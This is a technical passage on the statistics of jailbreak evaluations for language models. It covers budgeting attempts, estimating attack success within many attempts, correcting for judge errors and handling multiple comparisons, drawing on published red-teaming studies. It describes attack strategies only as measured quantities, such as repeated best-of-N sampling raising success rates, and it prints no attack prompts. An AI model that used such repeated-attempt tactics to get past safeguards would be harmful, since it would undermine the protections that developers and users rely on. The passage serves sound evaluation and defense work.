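Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, compared ways to spend a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Repeating every call three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that first added questions and then varied the prompts. Neither study involved attacks, but the variance formula leads to the same preference. Suppose that half of the 0.08 from repeats in the invented example comes from runs and half from responses. A budget of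 1,000 responses then gives:

| Requests | Runs per request | Responses per run | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.3 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 1 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 5 | 5 | 4.7 |

This table assumes that runs cost nothing, which is far from true for some attacks. If the requests already exist and each gets one run, the best number of responses per run is

K = √[V_responses × c_run / ((V_requests + V_runs) × c_response)]

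where c_run is the cost of a run and c_response the cost of generating and judging one response. For the AdvBench attack, with its 256,000 forward passes per request, and responses of 512 tokens, a run costs roughly 500 times as much as a response. With the variances above, K is about 13. The exact number matters little. At equal total cost, 13 responses per run reduce the variance by 21% compared with one, and five responses reduce it by 19%. For a comparison between two models, the variances in the formula should be those of the differences, which usually makes K larger.

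A pilot study can estimate the variances, but two runs per request are too few. When Ning and colleagues increased the number of runs from two to five on the same 48 questions, the estimated share of variance from runs rose from 16.5% to 55%.

If only a fixed list of requests matters, giving more of the responses to the requests with the most variable results can reduce the standard error. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, suggests a pilot on every question, followed by extra responses in proportion to each question's standard deviation. In the first invented example, an ideal allocation of 1,000 responses would reduce the standard error for the 200 listed requests from 0.9 to 0.7 points, but for requests in general only from 2.2 to 2.1. A small pilot can also mislead, because a request that fails both times has an observed standard deviation of zero and would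 get no more responses, even if it succeeds one time in ten.

For a claim about requests in general, the budget should go in this order:

1. If all requests share one attack string, generate several strings.
2. Use every independent request available before repeating any, with one run each. Draw one response per run if runs are cheap and about five or more if they are expensive.
3. Once the requests run out, spend what remains on fresh runs of the whole attack. Extra responses to old prompts are worth buying only when a new run costs many times as much as a response.

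## Success within many attempts

Averaging several responses to a request estimates how often a single attempt succeeds. But an attacker who can keep trying needs only one success, so many papers count a request as broken if the judge labels any of K responses harmful. This rule estimates a different quantity, and it can change which of two models looks safer.

### From one request to a set

If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ, so

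P(success within K) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The chance of at least one success within 90 attempts is about 60%, although no single attempt has become more effective.

For a set of requests with different chances pᵢ, the rate is the average over requests:

ASR(K) = 1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

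The success rate within K attempts depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, as well as on the average chance. In the earlier invented example, chances followed a Beta(0.2, 0.8) distribution with an average of 20%. If every request had a 20% chance, ten attempts at each would break 89% of them. With the Beta distribution, ten attempts break only 46% and 100 attempts break 66%, because many attempts go to requests that have already broken or have almost no chance of breaking. For a given average, more variation between requests always lowers the rate when K is 2 or more.

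### How a ranking reverses

In an invented example, an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each attempt against model A, whatever the request. Against model B, it always succeeds on 10% of requests and never succeeds on the rest.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 10% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 10% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 10% |

Model A looks twice as safe at one attempt and far less safe at 100. These are exact probabilities, so sampling error doesn't explain the reversal. Both rankings are correct, but the one-attempt ranking suits a concern about single careless queries, while the 100-attempt ranking suits a concern about a determined attacker with an automated script.

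Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found a similar pattern when they compared two defenses on the model Gemma-2-9B, with 100 attempts on each of 100 requests. The attack succeeded on 0.2% of single attempts against one defense and 4.4% against the other. This nearly twentyfold difference disappeared when they counted the requests on which the attack succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. The attack's 23 or so successes against the first defense were spread over 12 requests, while its 440 or so against the second fell on 10. That gap of two requests is too small to rank the defenses.

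The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of attempts grows. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran two attacks against GPT-4.1-mini on 159 HarmBench requests. Their fitted distributions imply single-attempt success rates of about 27% for the first attack and 15% for the second. By 15 attempts the second attack was ahead, and by 1,000 it had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the first.

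### Comparisons with unequal attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% against Llama 2 13B Chat and a rival had 31%. The first attack generated 392 responses per request, eight under each of 49 decoding settings (temperature and similar options). A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge graded only that one. The rival attack generated a single response per request. Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%. The two rates therefore estimate different things, and the gap is not evidence that the first attack is better.

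They then reran the first attack's setup with 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every decoding setting. On the 13B model, the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the rate within 49 attempts rose with temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero on others. The average chance therefore barely changed, but many more requests could be broken with repeated attempts. Most of the gain came from combining varied output with many attempts, although the original study had attributed it to the decoding settings themselves.

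In another experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with no attack at all, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0. The success rate was 83%. An earlier study tested 17 attacks on the same requests, with about 50 attempts each. The best attack reached 88% on this model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a paper that reports success within K attempts should show that its attack beats K plain repetitions of the request.

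Nguyen and colleagues also repeated plain requests at an ordinary temperature of 0.8. On 50 AdvBench requests, a language model judge counted no successes against Llama 2 7B in the single-response test and 25 within 100 attempts. Some of the 25 may be grading errors, since each extra response adds another chance of a false positive.

In the same study, one attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, and its success rate was 32 percentage points higher than that of another attack, which was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the first attack's success rate was 50 points lower than the second's. The change also reduced the first attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

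Trying several versions of an attack also adds attempts. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested three prompt templates for one attack on 100 requests. Against Mistral-7B, the templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of requests, and at least one of them succeeded on 88%. They conclude that the templates expose different weaknesses, which may be true, but running the best template three times would also have succeeded on more requests than running it once, and they did not test this for comparison. A success rate across three templates is therefore not comparable to one from a single template, even if both papers call the result an ASR.

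### Estimating the rate from stored responses

With exactly K responses per request, each request still gives a single 0 or 1, so the intervals and tests for single attempts still work. Zhang and colleagues applied McNemar's exact test to two attacks that succeeded on 16 and 13 of the same 100 requests within 100 attempts. Only the first attack succeeded on ten of the requests, and only the second succeeded on seven, which gives a p-value of 0.63.

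If the evaluator has stored more responses than K, a better estimator uses all of them. For a request with c successes among M responses, it is

1 − C(M − c, K) / C(M, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and equals zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of K responses that contain no success. Each set is a possible K-attempt trial, so averaging over all the sets gives an unbiased estimate for any K up to M. Researchers who test code generation use the same estimator under the name pass@k.

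For example, suppose one of ten responses succeeded and K is 5. Of the 252 possible sets of five, 126 leave out the success, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ gives 41% instead. This second method gives estimates that are too low on average because (1 − p)ᴷ is a convex function of p, so random error in the estimated p raises its average value.

The ASR is the mean of these estimates over the requests. For a claim about requests in general, Miller's formula for graded scores gives the ASR's standard error. For a claim about a fixed list of requests, the only source of error is randomness in the attempts, and *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) gives an exact formula for the resulting variance. Storing 2K responses instead of K at least halves this variance.

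This luck matters most for strong defenses. When Zhang and colleagues repeated one test with a new seed and different hardware, the single-attempt success rate only fell from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the number of requests broken within 100 attempts fell from 15 to 8. With only about 20 successes in 10,000 attempts, the count changes considerably if a few of them fall on the same request instead of different ones.

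The estimator also assumes that the attempts are independent. Zhang and colleagues found that some of their own data violated this assumption. One attack always produced the same prompt, and the target model ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed, so all 100 attempts were identical apart from rounding noise. They raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the experiments. To check for this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A result far below 1 suggests that the attempts are not independent, although a defense that always returns the same refusal message will also produce a low result.

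Some attacks use each failure to improve the next prompt. Their attempts are not interchangeable, and the attack could not have produced a random set of five responses from such a search. For these attacks, an "attempt" should mean a whole attack run. Even for simpler attacks, a paper should state whether K counts fresh runs or repeated responses to one finished prompt. On average, K fresh runs succeed on at least as many requests as K responses to one prompt, because the attempts don't all depend on the same prompt.

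### Beyond the stored responses

The estimator works only for K up to M, the number of responses per request. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) proves that this is generally a limit of the data, so a different estimator would not remove it. The counts determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᴹ across requests, but ASR(K) depends on every power up to pᴷ, so the counts generally don't determine ASR(K) when K is greater than M.

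With one response per request (M = 1), an evaluator can't distinguish a model that breaks 10% of the time on every request from one that always breaks on 10% of requests and never on the rest. This is true no matter how many requests the evaluator tries. Yet within 100 attempts per request, the first model would break on nearly every request and the second on 10%. A second response per request would distinguish these two models, but not some other pairs. Adding requests only makes the estimates of the same M averages more precise.

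When an evaluator makes few attempts per problem, the uncertainty about success within many attempts varies widely from case to case. Singh and Singh used public records of 10,000 attempts on each of several hundred mathematics and programming problems to study what an evaluator could infer from 16 attempts per problem, even with unlimited problems. The share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 attempts was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in one of four cases and by a factor of more than 2,600 in another. With 64 attempts per problem, the uncertainty in the two cases from the MATH test fell to about 3%.

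They also give a simple bound that needs no model of how p varies. Let a and b be the ends of the Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of requests that survive all M attempts. Then for K larger than M,

aᴷᐟᴹ ≤ 1 − ASR(K) ≤ b

The surviving share can't rise above the upper limit with further attempts, because a request that has been broken once stays broken. The share falls fastest when every request has the same chance p of being broken on each attempt, which gives the lower limit. Suppose 40 of 100 requests survive 100 attempts each (invented data). The confidence interval for the surviving share is 30% to 50%. After 1,000 attempts, the share could be anywhere from almost zero (0.30¹⁰) to 50%, so ASR(1,000) is between 50% and 100%. A narrower range requires an assumption about how p varies between requests.

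### SABER

Feng and colleagues make such an assumption in a method called SABER. It assumes that the requests' chances of success follow a Beta(α, β) distribution and that attempts on the same request are independent, with the attack, response and judgment all sampled afresh. For large K, the surviving share then follows a power law:

1 − ASR(K) ≈ constant × K^(−α)

The method estimates α and β by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each request. The version that worked best starts from the observed rate at M attempts and uses only α:

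ASR(K) ≈ 1 − [1 − ASR(M)] × (M/K)^α

In the example with 40 survivors, α = 0.3 would give an ASR of 80% at 1,000 attempts. The ASR would be 75% with α = 0.2 and 84% with α = 0.4.

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on every combination of three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 attempts on each of the 159 requests and used 100 of them per request to predict ASR(1,000). SABER's error averaged 1.66 percentage points and was at most 6, while the shortcut of putting observed rates into 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ had an average error of 12.04 points.

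This is a good result for a tenfold extrapolation, but the average overstates SABER's accuracy. In six of the 12 combinations, the true rate was above 97%, which left little room for error. In the other six, SABER's average error was 2.5 points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, which is dangerous in a safety estimate because it understates the risk. The Beta distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test in nine combinations, was marginal in one, and failed in two.

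The method's confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in α but not in ASR(M). With 159 requests and a rate of 60%, ASR(M) alone has a standard error of 3.9 percentage points as an estimate for requests in general, so the interval is too narrow for claims about requests beyond those tested.

A Beta distribution also gives every request some chance of breaking, so the predicted ASR always approaches 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fraction π of requests can never break, so the curve levels off at 1 − π. But no finite number of attempts can distinguish a request with no chance of breaking from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, so the predicted ceiling depends heavily on the choice of statistical model.

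Zhang and colleagues applied a version of this extension to their own data, using a simpler fitting method. For three target models, it predicted rates of 55%, 19% and 9% at 100 attempts, compared with observed rates of 67%, 22% and 15%. Because the fitted model could not reproduce its own data, they did not use it to draw conclusions about larger budgets. With SABER's anchored formula, this problem would not be visible at K = M, where the formula matches the observed rate by construction, so the check should compare the predicted and observed curves at smaller K. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly warns that the standard curve-fitting methods rely on approximations that fail when samples are limited.

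### A bootstrap that loses successes

A bootstrap that draws requests with replacement and then redraws the attempts within each one can badly underestimate the rate of success within many attempts. A request with no observed success will have none in any resample, but a request with one success in 100 attempts loses it in 37% of resamples. The errors from redrawing attempts therefore all lower the resampled rate.

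Zhang and colleagues simulated this with 100 requests, 100 attempts on each, and a true 1% chance of success per attempt. The true success rate within 100 attempts was 63.4%, but the resampled rates centered on about 47%, and the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in only 4% of datasets. The bias also appears in their real results, where one estimate of 84% has an interval of 68% to 84%. They therefore use only the lower ends of these intervals, as cautious bounds.

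The remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which resamples requests together with all their responses and applies the combinatorial estimator to each resample. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in language models, resamples its entries this way. When K = M, each request's estimate is 0 or 1, so a Wilson interval is simpler, and it also works when no attack succeeds.

Resampling only the attempts and keeping the requests fixed causes a different error, because it ignores the uncertainty that comes from the choice of requests. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) reports simulations of this problem for agents that operate computers. Intervals from resampling only repeated runs contained the true average score 17% of the time. Resampling the test environments as well raised this to 56%, and also resampling the scenarios raised it to 95%.

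### Comparing two models

A fair comparison gives both models the same number of attempts on the same requests, and counts every template, decoding setting and parallel search toward that number. Attacks that use the same number of responses can still differ in effort, as Nguyen and colleagues note, because some also use other models or long calculations to prepare each prompt. A paper should report this preparation separately.

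The stopping rule must also match across models. Many attack programs stop at the first success to save money. This doesn't bias the success rate within K attempts if the same judge decides when to stop and what counts as a success, and if every unbroken request gets all K attempts. The share of requests broken by attempt k then gives the whole curve up to K. But the combinatorial estimator no longer suits the stored responses, and dividing each request's successes by its attempts overstates the single-attempt rate. For a request with a 10% chance per attempt, one success divided by the number of attempts it took averages about 26%. A time limit or spending cap can also give a slower or more expensive model fewer attempts, which makes it look safer.

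If the budget allows, researchers should collect all M responses from both models without stopping early, and plot ASR(K) for every K from 1 to M. If the curves cross, which model is safer depends on the number of attempts, and the paper should report the crossing point instead of choosing one K. If the comparison must use a single K, the researchers should fix it before they see the results.

The bootstrap for the interval should resample whole requests, keeping both models' responses to each, and subtract one model's curve from the other's in every resample. The ordinary paired standard error, calculated from the difference between the two models' estimates on each request, also works at any given K.

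With 100 requests and 100 responses to each, the difference between the models in the opening table would have a standard error of about 3 points at 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Model A's 5-point advantage at one attempt would often not be statistically significant. Its 30-point disadvantage at ten attempts would be about nine standard errors.

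## Errors made by the judge

The usual standard errors and tests assume that the judge's labels are correct. If a judge has the same false positive and false negative rates on two models, the measured gap between their ASRs is smaller than the true gap but has the same sign. If its error rates differ between the models, it can create a gap between two equally vulnerable models or reverse a real one.

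### From the true rate to the judged rate

Let θ be the true ASR, the rate that a judge without errors would find. The judge's true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it labels as successes. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels as successes. Every judged success is either a harmful response that the judge caught or a harmless one that it flagged by mistake, so

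Expected ASR = TPR × θ + FPR × (1 − θ)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true ASR of 50%. The judge labels 80% of responses correctly for each model, yet the expected ASRs are 46% and 60%. These figures imply the following error rates:

| | TPR | FPR | Accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 80% | 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46% |
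| Model B | 90% | 30% | 80% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% |

More requests make this false difference more likely to be statistically significant, because the standard error shrinks while the gap stays at 14 points. With 50 requests per model, the difference would be significant in an unpaired test at the 5% level about 29% of the time. That rises to about 52% with 100 requests and 98% with 400. The test correctly detects a difference between the judged rates, but the true rates are the same.

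If the TPR and FPR are the same for both models, the formula gives

Expected difference = (TPR − FPR) × (θ_A − θ_B)

The factor TPR − FPR is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With a judge that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 8 points.

For well-defended models, the FPR matters most because nearly all responses are harmless. With a true ASR of 2% and a TPR of 90%, an FPR of 1% gives an expected measured ASR of 2.8%, and an FPR of 3% gives 4.7%. In the second case, most of the judged successes are false positives.

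Judges make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study whose judges often misclassified a distinctive safe behavior of Claude 2.1 as compliance but rarely made this error on other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge gave 64% and 36%.

### Eight judges on the same responses

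Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much the choice of judge matters when everything else stays fixed. They ran two attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with all 520 AdvBench requests, producing 2,080 responses. Eight judges labeled them: a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different prompts. The first author also labeled the 1,040 responses to the weaker attack by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

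The human labels gave ASRs of 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3 (p = 0.66, Fisher's exact test). Six of the eight judges also gave the two models ASRs within one percentage point of each other. The HarmBench classifier gave Llama-2 a higher ASR, but the difference (p = 0.03) was no longer significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests. OpenAI's Moderation service gave Llama-3 a higher ASR, with a corrected p-value of 0.03.

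The reported rates and error counts show how the two judges reached opposite results:

| Judge | Model | Harmful responses caught | Harmless responses flagged | Judged ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-2 | 17 of 22 | 6 of 498 | 4.4% |
| HarmBench classifier | Llama-3 | 10 of 26 | 0 of 494 | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-2 | 7 of 22 | 11 of 498 | 3.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | Llama-3 | 6 of 26 | 34 of 494 | 7.7% |

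The HarmBench classifier missed 16 successful attacks on Llama-3, 14 of which were responses to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 harmless Llama-3 responses as harmful. Of these, 32 were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. OpenAI Moderation classifies based on the response alone, so it can flag a refusal that mentions a bomb.

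The cutoff for a graded judge also affects the ASR. With one prompt that asked GPT-4o for a score from 1 to 5, the ASR was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as successes and 1.3% when only a 5 did.

Large differences depended much less on the choice of judge. All eight judges scored the second attack higher than the first, by 58 to 91 points.

One person provided the human labels, which Wan and colleagues treat as a reference point instead of ground truth. The labels also don't show that the two models are equally vulnerable, since a 95% interval for the difference in their attack success rates runs from about −1.8 to 3.3 percentage points. With only 22 and 26 harmful responses, the estimates of each judge's true positive rate are rough.

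### An audit of the hard cases

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with 6,642 human labels. (One passage gives 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 labels add up to 6,642.) The responses came from four open models given 100 HarmBench requests, either plain or with one of four attack methods. Labelers rated each response from 1 to 5, and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful.

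On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model under attack. For plain requests, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on the larger Gemma model.

These figures measure accuracy on only part of an evaluation. To save effort, human labelers checked only the responses that another judge, from StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. This leaves out the obvious refusals, which judges usually label correctly. In the study by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 hand-labeled responses. The audit shows that judges are unreliable on the remaining hard cases, which can decide a close comparison.

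*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported ASR had the lowest after correction. But the correction can only lower a rate, because the study has no labels for responses that the first judge classified as safe. If that judge misses more successes on one model than on another, the corrected comparison is still biased.

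False positives also accumulate when any of K responses can count as a success. If a model never complies and the judge's errors are independent, a false positive rate of 1% would produce an ASR of 63% within 100 attempts. Real errors tend to recur on the same request, which lowers this figure, but a person should still check the flagged responses before a paper reports such a rate.

Asking several judges only partly solves the problem. In the audit, agreement between judges did not reliably predict whether they were right. Asking the same judge again helps even less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* collected ten verdicts per item from seven open models that checked answers to reasoning questions. On the main test set, the ten verdicts held only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

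### Standard errors that leave out the judge

Researchers who use one judge with one prompt have made two choices that another team might have made differently. Messing uses the term "total evaluation error" for the combined uncertainty from items, judges, wording and repeated runs. To measure it, Messing had three judges use five versions of the judging prompt to rate 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark.

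Differences between the judges' average ratings accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall safety rate, disagreements about particular items for 16.7%, and differences in how judges reacted to the wording for 12.4%. The wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, ordinary standard errors were 53 to 70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide.

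Adding items does not reduce the error that comes from the judge. Messing simulated this with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models answered better. The simulation tested how often ordinary 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average result across three judges and five prompts. They did so reasonably often with 100 matches, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. In the safety application, using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by a projected 49%, at nine times the cost.

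The method measures how consistent the judges are, so it can't detect an error that they all share. A variance estimated from three judges is also rough. More importantly for comparisons, Messing's decomposition doesn't yet include strictness that varies by model. This variation distorts the difference between two ASRs, whereas much of the effect of a judge being equally strict with both models cancels out. The 53 to 70% figure therefore should not be applied to a difference between two ASRs. A simple first check is to compute the difference separately under each judge.

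### Correcting the rate

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the first formula for θ gives the true rate:

θ̂ = (p̂ − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Here p̂ is the judged ASR. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is when the test for it is imperfect. To apply it, the researcher has people label a sample of responses from each model and compares their labels with the judge's.

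The estimated error rates add their own uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance as approximately

Var(θ̂) = [p̂(1 − p̂)/n + θ̂² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − θ̂)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] / (TPR − FPR)²

where n is the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in a separate labeled sample. In their simulations, with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, intervals from the raw judge labels almost never contained the true rate. The corrected intervals did so about 95% of the time, with 1,000 judged and 200 labeled responses.

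Take invented data based on the 46% and 60% example. The judge grades 400 responses from each model, and people label another 200 from each, of which 100 are harmful. For model A, the judge flags 76 of the harmful responses and 16 of the harmless ones. For model B, it flags 90 and 30. The corrected rates are

A: (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 50%

B: (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 50%

The corrected rates have standard errors of 6.3 and 6.1 points, compared with about 2.5 for each uncorrected rate. The uncorrected difference between the models is 14 points, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 20.8. The corrected difference is zero, with a 95% interval from −17.2 to 17.2. Both intervals are calculated by treating the models as independent samples.

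A bootstrap can replace the variance formula and handle clusters and paired requests. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) redraws the clusters and both error rates 10,000 times and applies the correction each time. However, an observed TPR of 100% never varies in a bootstrap. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) avoids this by drawing the error rates from Beta posteriors with a Jeffreys prior. Its correction reduced a difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 points, but with only 48 labeled rows per condition, the interval included zero.

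### Separate error rates for each model

Labeling responses from only one model, or pooling the labels from both, saves effort but can make the comparison worse. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier has a pooled TPR of 56% and a pooled FPR of 0.6%. Correcting with these rates raises one model's ASR from 4.4% to 6.9% and the other's from 1.9% to 2.4%. The false gap grows from 2.5 to 4.5 percentage points because the correction divides it by TPR − FPR.

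*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a more extreme case on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw labels put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting this estimate with the same error rates for both models moved it further from the truth, to −33 points, with an interval from −49 to −19. With separate error rates for each model, the estimate was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to 53 points because the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

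Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's TPR − FPR for each model, and the difference between the models, with confidence intervals. An interval for that difference that includes zero is not enough to justify using the same error rates for both models. On mathematics questions the intervals did include zero, but correcting with shared error rates still produced a significant difference between two nearly equal models.

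### When human labels alone are better

In the invented example, estimating the ASRs directly from the 200 human labels per model would give an interval of −9.8 to 9.8 points for the difference, much narrower than the corrected one. The correction uses more data, but dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also states that the standard error grows roughly in proportion to 1/(TPR − FPR).

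Lee and colleagues derive when the correction is worth its cost. Suppose the judge grades an unlimited number of responses and is equally accurate on harmful and harmless ones. For the corrected rate to be more precise than the same human labels used alone, the judge's accuracy has to exceed these values:

| True ASR | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 85% |
| 20% | 89% |
| 5% | 96% |
| 1% | 99% |

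None of the seven language model judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark. The correction can still be worthwhile if a large labeled set from the same model and attack already exists.

Prediction-powered inference is usually a better way to combine the two kinds of labels. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge:

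θ̂ = human rate on labeled responses + λ × (judged rate on the other responses − judged rate on labeled responses)

The weight λ depends on how well the judge's labels correlate with the human ones. For a poor judge, it is close to zero, which leaves the estimate from human labels almost unchanged. In the invented example, the interval for the difference would be −8.5 to 8.5 points, slightly narrower than with human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found this method more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction.

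Prediction-powered inference requires the labeled responses to be a random sample from the same model and attack. The Rogan-Gladen correction allows a different mix of harmful and harmless responses, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Neither method is reliable when the judge is very poor. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference got the direction of the difference right but overestimated its size, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

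Low success rates also make it hard to estimate how often the judge misses harmful responses, because a random sample contains few of them. At an ASR of 5%, 200 labelled responses would include only about ten harmful ones. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had three labels for estimating one of the judge's two error rates on a film dataset, and three of the four corrected rates for that dataset fell below zero.

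It is often more efficient to label all the responses that the judge flagged and a random sample of the rest. The true rate is then

θ̂ = share flagged × share of flagged responses that are harmful + share not flagged × share of unflagged responses that are harmful

The first term is the precision correction from the audit, and the second adds the successes that the judge missed. If the judge flags 20 of 400 responses and people find 12 of them harmful, the first term is 3%. If people also check 100 of the 380 unflagged responses and find 2 harmful, the second term is 1.9%, and the estimate is 4.9%. The interval has to account for the second term being based on only two harmful responses.

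### When human labelers disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that labelers agree or follow a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. That procedure needs a written criterion. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that a judge's accuracy has no clear meaning without such a definition.

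At least two people should label each response in the sample independently, without knowing which model wrote it or what the judge's verdict was. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed its labelers the judge's verdict and acknowledges that this biases their labels toward that verdict.

Discussion or a third labeler can settle disagreements that come from slips or missing expertise. The remaining errors matter most when the attack success rate (ASR) is low. If labelers mark 2% of harmless responses as harmful, a true ASR of 3% is measured as about 5%.

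Other disagreements reflect different views of what counts as harm, such as whether an obviously absurd fake news story should count. A majority vote would hide these disagreements, so the researchers should instead repeat the whole comparison with each labeler's labels, or under each criterion, and report every difference in attack success rate with its interval. If one labeler's results favor model A and another's favor model B, the data don't support a ranking until the researchers choose and defend a criterion.

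## Comparing several models at once

A table of attack success rates lets readers compare any two models, and each comparison is another chance of a false alarm. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* includes seven models, which make 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs. If all seven were equally robust, tests at the 5% level would still produce about one significant difference on average (21 × 0.05 = 1.05). The chance of at least one false alarm would be about 44% if the estimates were roughly normal and equally precise. This is lower than the 66% for 21 independent tests because pairs that share a model tend to produce false alarms together.

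### Bonferroni and Holm

The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one false alarm in a set of tests. The Bonferroni correction keeps it at or below 5% by running each of the m tests at a significance level of 0.05/m. This works even if the tests are dependent, because the probability that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their probabilities.

Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, showed that the thresholds can loosen along the way:

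1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger, stop, because nothing is significant.
3. Otherwise call it significant and compare the next with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That one and all larger ones are not significant.

In this invented example, a developer compares a new model, A, with six rivals. A has the lowest ASR.

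| Rival | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Holm-adjusted p-value | False-discovery threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.001 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 | 0.006 | 0.0083 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100 | 0.045 | 0.0167 |
| D | 0.012 | 0.0083 | 0.0125 | 0.048 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.031 | 0.0083 | 0.0167 | 0.093 | 0.0333 |
| F | 0.045 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | 0.093 | 0.0417 |
| G | 0.200 | 0.0083 | 0.0500 | 0.200 | 0.0500 |

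Without correction, A differs significantly from five rivals. With Bonferroni only B remains, and with Holm B, C and D do.

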